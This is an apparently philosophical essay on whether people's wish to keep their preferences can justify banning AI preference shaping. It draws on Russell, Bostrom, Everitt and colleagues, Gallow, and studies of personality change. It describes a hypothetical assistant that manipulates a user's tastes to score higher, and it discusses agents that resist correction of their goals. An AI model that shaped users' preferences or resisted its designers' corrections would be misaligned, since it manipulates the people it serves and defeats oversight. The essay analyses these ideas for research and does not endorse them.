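# Can people's own wish not to have their preferences changed justify a ban on AI preference shaping?

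## Why can an AI satisfy preferences by changing them?

Much research on making AI systems safe starts from the idea that an AI should give people what they prefer. A system with that aim can succeed either by changing the world to fit what a person wants or by changing what the person wants to fit the world. Regulators and AI companies have written rules against some forms of preference change, and these rules need a justification. The usual justifications appeal to the value of autonomy or the wrongness of manipulation, which does little to persuade someone who doubts that anything is objectively valuable. One proposed defence, which tries to avoid relying on such values, is that people want their preferences left alone, and an AI meant to satisfy preferences has to count that preference along with the others.

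### Preferences about preferences

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Economists usually infer it from choices, pollsters ask people for it, and many philosophers care most about the ranking a person would hold on reflection. These rankings can differ. For example, a man may buy cigarettes every morning, tell his doctor that he would rather not smoke, and on reflection agree with what he told the doctor. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. The narrower definition is enough here because a machine that has to compare outcomes needs a ranking.

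Preferences can also be about other preferences. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Sometimes a person wants only to feel the desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what craving is like, but doesn't want to take the drug. In other cases, the person wants a particular desire to move him to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop, and wants to act on the desire to stop. Frankfurt considered second-order volitions essential to being a person.

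A *second-order preference*, or meta-preference, is the same idea in terms of rankings. It is a preference about which preferences one has. A *stability preference* is a second-order preference that one's preferences stay as they are, or at least that nobody else change them. Someone can have a second-order preference without having a stability preference, like the unwilling addict, who would be delighted to lose his craving.

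A *preference-change preference* is a preference about how one's preferences come about. Someone may be glad if a year of lessons leaves her loving music that used to bore her, but furious to learn that a hypnotist had produced the same love. Franklin and colleagues distinguish such preferences from second-order ones because a person may approve of the preference she ends up with and still object to how she got it. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that subliminal influence leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. On that account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable ways to change preferences, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable.

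### A target that seems to need no objective values

*Moral error theory* is the view that people make moral judgements as claims about objective truth, and that none of these claims is true. J. L. Mackie defended it in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Error theorists think the sentence "cruelty is wrong" resembles a sentence about witches, because it is meant to describe something that doesn't exist. Error theorists still have preferences. If a woman would rather play the violin than watch television, that is a psychological fact whether or not anything is objectively valuable.

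This makes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for advanced AI look attractive. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine should begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask people what they want and to let them switch it off.

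In a passage of his book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that machines should learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", with billions of separate models if necessary. He denies that he wants to install a value system in anything. He uses "value" as a technical term for how desirable something is to somebody, covering anything "from pizza to paradise". He also told Gardels that such a machine would reflect the variety of human outlooks without further effort. If an action affected only people with communitarian values, the machine would follow those values. Where people's preferences conflict, there will be trade-offs whoever makes the decision.

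His reasons are practical. Getting values exactly right is very hard, and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He does not argue from error theory, but an error theorist can take over his *preference-satisfaction target* with some relief. An instruction to promote justice seems to presuppose that there is such a thing as justice to promote. An instruction to satisfy preferences seems to presuppose only that people have them. (Whether the target really gets by without any value of its own is a harder matter, since somebody still has to choose it.)

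The target is also close to ordinary practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the preference-based approach dominant in the theory and practice of the field. They find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the comparisons shape its later behaviour. They reject the approach and argue that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people concerned should negotiate and agree on.

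### Ada and the violin

Suppose an assistant has only this target and serves one person, Ada, who would rather spend her evenings playing the violin than doing anything else. The assistant scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how fully Ada's life at the end of the year will satisfy the preferences she has then.

The assistant could help her learn the violin. It would find her a teacher, schedule her practice and keep her going through the dull months. By the end of the year she would play fairly well but wish she played better, so this plan scores 60. Or the assistant could make her prefer short videos. It would offer her a clip whenever she was tired, learn which clips kept her watching, and stop reminding her to practice. By the end of the year she would rather watch videos than play, and because the videos never run out, she would have nearly everything she wanted. This plan scores 90, so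 an assistant that chooses by score will choose it.

A little notation shows where the gap lies. Let *a* be a plan, O(*a*) the outcome it leads to, P(*a*) the preferences Ada has once the assistant has carried it out, and S the degree to which an outcome satisfies a set of preferences. The assistant looks for the plan with the highest value of

S(O(*a*), P(*a*)).

If Ada's preferences were the same under every plan, the assistant could raise S only by bringing about a better outcome for her. But P depends on *a*, so the assistant can also raise S by changing her preferences. This will often be easier, since some tastes are much easier to satisfy than others.

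The assistant is working correctly and has not misread Ada. A more accurate model of her would only help it pick the clips that change what she wants. Making the assistant uncertain about her preferences, as Russell proposes, does not by itself prevent this, because it may be unsure about much else in her life and still predict with confidence that she will want videos in December. Perhaps her December preferences should not count, but the target as stated does not specify which date's preferences to satisfy, and whether the earlier or the later Ada should judge the change is a separate problem.

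In this example, the assistant changes Ada's preferences as a means to a higher score. A video company might change them as an end in itself. An assistant that offered clips only to help her relax, while foreseeing that she would give up practising, would change them as a side effect. The term *preference shaping* covers all three cases.

Russell knew of the difficulty, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his book for a list of open challenges that includes preference change. Franklin and colleagues call any attempt to build AI around Russell's target "futile" unless it acknowledges that AI can change what people prefer.

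### Can a conversation with an AI change what people prefer?

Ada's assistant is invented, but recommender systems resemble it. This software, which picks the next song or clip, infers a user's tastes from behaviour and then influences that behaviour with its suggestions. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour also affects preferences, since people often come to like a thing after doing it. This can create a feedback loop in which the system helps to create the tastes it then serves. The mechanism is plausible, but their paper is a call for research and reports no new experiment.

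There is experimental evidence that conversation with an AI can change people's preferences. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran preregistered experiments around three national elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured which candidate the participants preferred. More than 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the models shifted opposition voters by roughly 10 points. The researchers judged these effects larger than those that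 video advertisements typically have.

The experiment mainly measured a preference, since participants ranked one candidate above another, but beliefs were heavily involved. The models persuaded mostly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it false, and a voter who changes sides after hearing a new claim about taxes may still want the same things from a government. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation with an AI can change a stated ranking. It does not show that the conversation changed anyone's *final goals*, the things a person wants for their own sake, as happens in Ada's case. The models also persuaded because they were instructed to, not because they had learned that persuasion was a way to score well on a preference-satisfaction target.

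### What the existing rules appeal to

The European Union already bans some of the ways an AI could shape preferences. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets several further conditions. It must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

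The conditions in point (a) don't include whether the person minds. The same amendments added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people that does depend on the explicit consent of the person shown, so the omission in point (a) is not just a matter of drafting style. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which gives the official reasons for the manipulation ban, refers to people's "autonomy, decision-making and free choices". It touches on the person's own wishes only in a mention of "unwanted behaviours" and in an allowance for lawful medical treatment, with explicit consent as an example of what makes the treatment lawful. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the ban's purpose in almost Kantian terms, referring to AI systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

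Article 5 therefore applies a separate standard of manipulation and harm. It would probably not help Ada, because her assistant doesn't have to deceive her and a taste for short videos is hardly what the Act means by significant harm. The article also covers distorted behaviour and decisions but doesn't mention altered preferences.

Developers' own rules are more mixed. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance where this is not in the person's "genuine interest". It says acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which appeals to an idealised form of the user's own wishes. But it also tells Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, and it counts flattery and manipulation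 among the things people see as corrosive. That standard comes from outside the individual user, who may enjoy flattery.

OpenAI leans further towards an outside standard. Its *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The company revised the document in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, with no exception for users who would rather not have that ability strengthened.

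### The internal argument

An error theorist can support any of these rules as a matter of taste or policy, but cannot say that autonomy is objectively valuable or that manipulation is objectively wrong. That leaves an *internal ground*, a justification that uses only preferences people actually have. Ada's example suggests how such a justification might work. In January she would rather play the violin, and she may also prefer to remain someone who would rather play it. The score of 90 did not include that second preference. The full argument has six premises and a conclusion.

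1. The AI's aim is to satisfy the preferences that people actually have.
2. Those preferences include second-order preferences.
3. A person who keeps her present preferences is usually likelier to get what she now prefers, so by her own lights she has a reason to keep them.
4. People do in fact have a stability preference: they prefer that their preferences stay as they are, or at least that others not change them.
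5. Preference shaping frustrates the stability preference, and the preferences a person has before the change are the ones by which to judge it.
6. The stability preference outweighs whatever satisfaction the shaping would bring, or else acts as a *veto*, a limit on what the AI may do to her whatever the other preferences add up to.
7. Therefore an AI with this aim should not shape people's preferences.

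## Does having a goal give a person a reason to keep it?

The third premise of the internal argument links wanting something to wanting to keep wanting it. In January, Ada hopes to be playing the violin in December. She will probably be playing it if she still prefers the violin by then, and probably won't be if she has come to prefer videos. So, given what she wants in January, she has a reason to keep the preference. The best-known version of this reasoning comes from work on AI, where researchers worry about machines that resist having their goals corrected. The internal argument applies the same reasoning to people, who differ from those machines in ways that affect whether it holds.

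### From a goal to its protection

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system ranks higher. Omohundro called this tendency to protect it a drive, meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the tendency *goal-content integrity*. Spelled out, the argument for it goes like this.

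1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. Whether the goal comes about depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. The agent will do more for the goal later if it still has the goal.
4. So keeping the goal makes the goal likelier to come about.
5. So an agent that takes suitable means to its ends has a reason, now, to prevent changes to the goal.

The reason in the last step is purely instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a person as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and none of the five steps requires those ends to be good. A man who wants a complete set of Hungarian stamps has this kind of reason as much as a woman who wants to cure malaria. An error theorist can therefore take "she has a reason to keep the goal" to mean only that keeping it helps to bring about what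 she wants.

The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals constantly as it learns, and Ada should drop her plan to practise scales for an hour a day if her teacher knows a better exercise. He thinks that for software, keeping final goals is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies has little need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. He thinks survival may seem more fundamental among people because most of them want to survive for its own sake.

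### When changing a goal pays

Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- *Social signalling.* If others can see what an agent wants, the agent may do better by wanting something else. Nobody will strike a bargain with a partner who would break it whenever that paid. The agent might therefore come to value keeping its word for its own sake, and let others check that it does.
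- *Other people's preferences.* Others may care what the agent's goals are, which can give it a reason to change them, whether to please those people or to spite them.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent may want to become the sort of agent that certain values move, such as compassion.
- *Storage costs.* A goal may take up a lot of memory or thought and hardly ever make a difference to what the agent does. Deleting it can then be worthwhile.

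All four have human versions. A man may try to lose his taste for gambling because his wife hates it, or because he wants to be a person who doesn't care about money. The entry about an agent's own goals matters most for the internal argument, because it describes a second-order preference, and Bostrom's example of one favours change. Ada might want to keep her love of the violin but become less competitive. The argument for goal-content integrity gives her an instrumental reason to keep both traits, but we can't use it to predict which one she would rather lose.

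Bostrom also concedes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. He thinks this is partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who discovers that she never cared about money has changed her belief about her goals, but may not have changed the goals. But he accepts that people sometimes willingly change the goals themselves. His example is a person who decides to have a child. She may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, although when she decides she doesn't particularly value it and may not even like children.

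He offers several ways to square this with the argument. The future parent may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way. She may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and the change in her goals may come with them. Or she may be resolving an inconsistency among her goals. Any of these could be true of a particular parent, but each explains a willing change of goals by finding a present goal that the change serves, and with enough ingenuity one can nearly always find such a goal. If every willing change counts as serving some other present goal, goal-content integrity predicts very little about which changes people will resist. A goal is still a reason for its own protection, but this doesn't establish how much weight that reason has against everything else a person wants.

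### Which goals judge the future?

The argument assumes that the agent judges its future by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes that assumption explicit and proves what follows with and without it.

In their model an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every history, meaning everything that has happened so far, a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the numbers it expects, multiplying each later step by a further factor γ (gamma), which is less than 1, so that the near future counts for more. Let *u*₁ be the utility function it starts with, *u*₂ the one it has after the first step, and so on, and let *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ be the histories up to each step. An agent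 that judges the future by its present utility function expects a total of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic, provided it also foresees that its later self will act on whatever utility function it has by then. Their hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards:

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

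The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total utility by adopting a utility function that gives every history a 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, whatever happens in the world. The paper gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that makes its utility 1 forever. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because its later self would be content with any move and would win fewer games.

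Ada's assistant scored its plans by S(O(*a*), P(*a*)). This is the hedonistic way of judging plans, except that the assistant changed Ada's preferences, not its own. If Ada judged the plans herself in the realistic way, she would score them by S(O(*a*), P₀), where P₀ is the preferences she has in January. The year of videos would then score very badly.

The model also contains an ignorant agent, which judges outcomes by its present utility function but predicts its future as though changes to itself would not affect what it does. It is therefore indifferent to such changes and may make a disastrous one by accident. People make the same mistake, as when a young lawyer takes a job at a large firm for the money, sure that she will still want to defend tenants in ten years, without considering how working there could change her.

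Everitt and colleagues proved that every change the realistic agent makes to itself is harmless by the standard of *u*₁, meaning that at each later step the agent still acts as well as it could have without the change. They needed no penalty for self-modification, and assumed that utility functions take no account of modifications, partly because some are useful, such as a faster way of computing the same decisions. The agent therefore has no preference about its own preferences, but it still protects them because of what it wants in the world.

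However, the theorem allows the agent to adopt a new utility function if its later behavior would be just as good when judged by the old one.

The result has unappealing implications when applied to people. The paper notes that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A person who reasoned this way would avoid any book that might change her mind about what matters, however good it was. Most people would think that excessive. The preference-change preferences described earlier, for learning and against manipulation, fit them better than a general wish to stay the same.

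### Is it a mistake to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to preserve a goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Bostrom's argument relies on means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means required for any goal the agent has.

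Suppose that Ada practises the violin as usual on Monday, then decides that evening to stop caring about it. She doesn't practise on Tuesday, but playing well is no longer one of her goals, so she isn't neglecting the means to any of them. It was still one of her goals on Monday, but she practised that day. So she doesn't seem to have been irrational on either day.

The natural reply is that she went wrong on Monday evening, when she dropped the goal even though she still wanted to be playing in December and knew that without the goal she wouldn't be. Keeping the goal was a means to achieving it. Similarly, a woman who wants her sister to read a letter next week but burns it today acts irrationally today, although her sister won't miss the letter until next week.

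Southan and colleagues accept this about ordinary means such as letters but treat the goal itself as a special case. They argue that an agent cannot fail to achieve a goal by abandoning it while it still has the goal, and that afterwards it is no longer failing at anything it is trying to do. But means-rationality is about taking the means to a goal, and a person can neglect them and still succeed by luck. A student who badly wants to pass an exam but doesn't revise has been irrational even if the exam happens to contain the only three questions she can answer. If keeping a goal is a necessary means to achieving it, Ada neglected that means on Monday, whatever she wanted afterwards.

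I think whether the reply succeeds depends on the kind of goal. Some goals apply only for as long as a person has them. Someone who looks forward to coffee at four wants it only if he still feels like coffee then, and he loses nothing if the craving has gone. Other goals don't have this condition. A dying father who wants his daughter to finish school wants her to finish even if he is no longer alive to want it. If a pill would make him stop caring about her schooling and leave her without his help, he would sacrifice what he wants by taking it.

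The realistic agent treats all its goals like the father's, because it applies *u*₁ to every later step. This is a feature of the model and doesn't follow from rationality alone. Everitt and colleagues make it a condition that the agent knows it should judge the future by its current utility function. Southan and colleagues could accept the theorem and still say that means-rationality alone doesn't guarantee this condition.

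Their objection is much weaker against a change that somebody else imposes. It concerns whether an agent breaks a rule of rationality by changing its own goal, and when the assistant changes Ada's goal, she hasn't done anything that could break such a rule. The preference-satisfaction target doesn't depend on these rules either. If Ada prefers in January to be playing in December, the assistant has to count that preference, even if she could have dropped it herself without being irrational. Premise 3 needs only the claim that keeping the goal usually helps achieve it.

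(The formal result doesn't settle the point directly, because Everitt and colleagues modelled only changes that an agent makes to itself. But a realistic agent that could foresee an outside interference and stop it would have the same reason to do so.)

One version of the timing problem does threaten the argument. Once the assistant has changed Ada's preferences, she no longer wants to play, so there is never a time when she wants to play but can't. If an unmet preference counts against the assistant only while someone still has it, the assistant hasn't frustrated any preference. The fifth premise, that the change should be judged by the earlier preferences, contradicts this and needs its own defence.

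### Would most agents keep their desires?

Even if dropping a goal is no mistake, agents might still tend to keep their goals because doing so is usually useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test this claim, along with Bostrom's other claims about what almost any intelligent agent would pursue. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

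In a simple case, Sia will choose between two outcomes, *a* and *b*. Before that, she can keep her desires or exchange them for new ones that would make her choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about which outcome she gets. Then she never gains from the exchange. If she prefers *a*, she is indifferent to it, since she gets *a* either way. If she prefers *b*, she should refuse.

Now suppose she may also care about whether her desires change. Because her desires are random, she is as likely to welcome a change as to dread it. If she keeps her desires, she can choose between "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". If she exchanges them, she gets "change and get *a*". Since two of the three prospects involve keeping her desires, Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of the three prospects are independent draws from the same distribution, each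 is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two-thirds.

Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, resource acquisition or most of the other items on the list, but he calls desire preservation the most plausible of them. He claims only that it holds in many decisions, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. In some decisions it fails. Suppose that Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left again. The best way for her to serve her present desire is to press the left button, even though doing so makes her lose that desire.

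Human desires are not random draws, so the two-thirds figure does not predict what anyone would choose, but the same mechanism applies to people. As long as Ada has her present preferences, she can use them to choose whatever she finds best in December. If somebody replaces them, she will choose using different ones. This matters only if the choice in December still depends on her.

### When an AI does the work

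Take a man called Tomas, who wants the river in his town to be clean enough to swim in ten years from now. If he goes on caring about it, he will sit through council meetings and badger the water company, and the river has a 0.8 probability of being clean. If he loses interest, the probability falls to 0.2. Let *v* be how much a clean river is worth to him today, compared with a dirty one. Keeping the goal is then worth

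0.8*v* − 0.2*v* = 0.6*v*,

and he should refuse to lose it unless the change would bring him something he now values more than that.

In the calculation, anything that makes a goal more likely to be achieved counts as promoting it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs some account of what it is to promote a goal, and philosophers have proposed alternatives to this probabilistic one. But the probabilistic account is the obvious one to use for a river.

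Suppose that a capable AI takes over the campaign. It drafts the objections, finds the illegal outflows, and will carry on for ten years whether or not Tomas still cares. The probability of success is 0.8 whether he keeps the goal or loses it, so keeping it is worth 0.8*v* − 0.8*v*, or zero. He may even have a small reason to let it go, because he loses sleep worrying about the river. This is Bostrom's storage-cost exception applied to a person.

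Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and may prefer not to bother acquiring it. In a footnote he mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A capable AI could make people's goals unnecessary in the same way. Once something else is looking after the river, a person's desire for a clean river no longer helps keep it clean.

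The formal results agree with the example. The realistic agent may adopt a new utility function as long as its behaviour remains just as good by the old one. Sia's bias disappears if somebody guarantees that, after the exchange, she will get whichever outcome she would have preferred before it. She then compares the better of two prospects with the better of two others, so the probability that she keeps her desires drops from two-thirds to one-half.

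All this assumes that the AI would keep working for the river after Tomas stopped caring about it. An AI that served only his current preferences would stop when he did. With neither of them working for the river, the probability might fall to 0.1, and his reason to keep the goal would grow to 0.7*v*. So an AI removes that reason by continuing to serve his old preference. Unfortunately, an AI that wanted to change Tomas could easily do this. It could secure the river before changing his preferences, and he would have no instrumental reason to object.

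He could still object if he cared about remaining the kind of man who loves the river. A stability preference can therefore have two different sources. It is *derived* if a person has it because keeping her goals helps to achieve them. It is *final* if she has it for its own sake and would want to keep her goals even if keeping them achieved nothing. The argument for goal-content integrity supports only derived stability preferences. Wherever an AI can do the work as well as the person, those lapse, and only a final stability preference still counts against the change. (Whether a final stability preference also protects itself from being changed is a further difficulty.)

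Not every goal can be handed over in this way. An AI could fill Ada's house with violin music, but she wants to play it herself. Paying or nagging her to keep playing after she had stopped enjoying it wouldn't satisfy her January self either, because she wanted to play with pleasure. Her liking for the violin is part of her goal, so taking it away damages the goal directly, and she can object to that without having any final preference about her preferences in general. Friendship and prayer are probably more like the violin than like cures and clean rivers, which anyone could provide. The more a person's goals resemble Tomas's, the more her protection depends on a final stability preference.

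### Are final values the ones people want to keep?

On one view, a person's final values are just the values she doesn't want to change, so everyone who has final values must want to keep them. Suppose she expects her opinions about taxes and schools to shift over the years and doesn't mind. On this view, those opinions were never final values. Her final value is something deeper, perhaps a standard for how her opinions ought to shift, which she does want to keep. If this view were right, the fourth premise would be true by definition, and nobody would need to ask people how they feel about change.

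This view doesn't fit ordinary changes of heart well. A man of twenty might love chess, and not for money or to sharpen his mind, yet not mind when a friend tells him that at forty he will probably care more about his garden. Chess is a final goal of his by the usual test, since he wants it for its own sake, but not by the proposed definition, since he doesn't mind losing that goal. The definition conflates wanting something for its own sake with wanting to go on wanting it.

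A defender could say that the man valued chess only as a means to absorbing activity, which gardening also provides. That may be true of some chess players, but at twenty this one would have refused to swap chess for an equally absorbing garden. If the defender answers every case by finding a deeper value that stayed the same, no change of heart could count against the view. Bostrom's explanations of the future parent have the same problem.

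Love is a better example for the defender. Most mothers would be horrified if they were offered a pill that would end their love for their son, even with a guarantee that someone else would look after him just as well. The son's prospects are 0.8 either way, so a mother has no derived reason to refuse the pill. Her horror reflects a strong final stability preference. This shows that people can have such preferences about some things they value for their own sake, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "final", because the chess player has a final goal and no such preference.

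The definition would also do little to help the internal argument, because it secures the fourth premise only by shrinking the set of values that the premise covers. The premise would not cover anything a person could bear to see change, including the chess and possibly the violin, so an AI would be free to shape all of that. How many people feel about their tastes and causes as the mother feels about her son is an empirical question that decision theory cannot answer.

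## Do people want their preferences left unchanged?

The fourth premise of the internal argument is the factual claim that people prefer their preferences to stay as they are, or at least prefer that others not change them. Psychologists have often asked people how they feel about changes to their personality or moral character, but much less often about changes to what they want. Their studies can still test the premise, but first we need to know what someone means when she says she doesn't want to be changed.

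Ada might want *no change at all*. She might want *no change by others*, but be happy to change herself. She might want *no hidden change*, but let people try to influence her openly. Or she might want *no change for the worse*, and not care who changes her or how. The table shows how she would react under each attitude to four things her assistant could do. "Better" and "worse" mean better and worse by the preferences she has now.

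| What Ada wants | Coaching she asked for | Open, unrequested persuasion towards a worse taste | Hidden steering towards a better taste | Hidden steering towards a worse taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| No change by others | Accepts | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| No hidden change | Accepts | Accepts | Objects | Objects |
| No change for the worse | Accepts | Objects | Accepts | Objects |

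Ada's switch from the violin to short videos belongs in the last column. She would object to it whichever attitude she had, so we can't tell from her objection which one she has. Much of the evidence likewise doesn't show which attitude people have.

People's wishes support a general ban on preference shaping only if they want others not to change their preferences. If they want no change at all, that also supports a ban, but the ban would stop the assistant from coaching Ada when she asked for it. A wish to avoid hidden changes supports only a ban on hidden shaping, and a wish to avoid changes for the worse supports only a ban on shaping that the person would now regard as a loss.

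### Most people want to change something about themselves

Personality psychologists usually describe people by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. About 85 to 95% of people who fill in standard questionnaires say they would like more of each, according to Hudson et al. (2018). In a 2014 survey cited in W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, the figures were 87 to 97%. More people wanted to change their emotional stability than any other trait.

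Saying you want to change takes little effort, but many people also say they are trying to. *Who in the world is trying to change their personality traits?* reports a survey of 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong. Just over 60% said they were currently trying to change their personality, and the share ranged from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. Students may be unusually keen on self-improvement, and the differences between countries are large, so the average is weak evidence about people in general.

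These results are hard to reconcile with a general wish for no change. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because a personality trait is a habitual way of thinking, feeling and acting rather than a goal. A student may want to be more conscientious only so that she can pass exams she already wants to pass. But some traits involve preferences. A shy man who becomes more extraverted will probably start to prefer parties to evenings at home, and he may want to become more extraverted for that reason.

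This evidence is consistent with the narrower attitudes, since the participants wanted to change themselves, knowingly, in directions that most people consider improvements. Hudson and Fraley also concluded in 2015 that people who want to change their traits can do so. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that Hudson and Fraley relied on self-reports and that something else, such as peer pressure, might have produced both the wish and the change. If peer pressure did, other people helped cause some of these changes.

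Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they would change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They also overpaid for future chances to indulge their present tastes. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of their earlier selves instead of measuring their actual change.

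Even if the illusion is real, it concerns what people expect, and someone can expect to stay the same without wanting to. But it is a reason to be cautious about how people answer researchers' questions about change, because someone who can't imagine losing her present tastes hasn't really considered whether she would mind.

### Traits that people want to keep

People are more protective of some traits than others. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Strohminger (2014) notes that empathy and kindness topped the list of fundamental traits.

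Most of the refusals came from people who still wanted to be different, even though refusing looks like a preference for stability. In the study, by Riis and colleagues, participants could say that they would take a pill to get better at something, that they wished they were better but wouldn't take a pill, or that they didn't wish to be better. According to a comment under the philosophy blog post *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009), having no wish to improve accounted for only 25% of the reluctance, while fear of "changing who I fundamentally am" accounted for 40%. That fear rose almost exactly in line with how fundamental people considered the trait. The 25% is probably too low for traits in general, because the researchers picked traits they expected many people to want to improve.

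Some people may simply have disliked the idea of a pill. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness* reports that 65.3% of 2,877 students at German universities flatly refused hypothetical drugs for improving mental performance. Likely side effects and high prices made students less willing to take them. People consider mental abilities such as concentration less fundamental to who they are, so protecting the self probably explains only part of this refusal. But a dislike of drugs can't explain why participants in the American studies refused some drugs more than others.

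Riis and colleagues also found that an advertising slogan could remove the difference. When the slogan presented a drug as enabling rather than enhancing a person's fundamental self, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer favoured changing less fundamental ones. Their reluctance seems to have depended partly on whether they thought the drug would bring out who they already were. An AI that is good with words could presumably reduce that reluctance in the same way.

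The method of change matters to people in other ways. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an experiment in which 293 Americans read about a programme that used either a pill or a video game to increase a 13-year-old bully's empathy. Participants disapproved of the pill but were open to other means, although both versions had the same aim. This is a preference-change preference, but participants applied it to a child, not to themselves.

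People also seem less interested in changing their moral traits than their other traits, even when nobody mentions a pill. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted those participants to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers allowed for the participants' current levels of each trait.

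People can want less change without minding a change. Someone with no plans to become more honest might still be pleased if it happened. She would presumably object if somebody made her less honest, but that would be a change for the worse.

### Do people identify with what they want to want?

The internal argument gives second-order preferences a special role. Frankfurt's unwilling addict makes this seem natural, because his wish to stop seems to reflect who he really is, while his craving doesn't. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, draws on experimental philosophy to argue that this intuition has a different source.

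Knobe starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed case, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and join her friends in using the drug. People tend to say that this aversion is part of her true self, which they wouldn't say if they located the true self in second-order desires.

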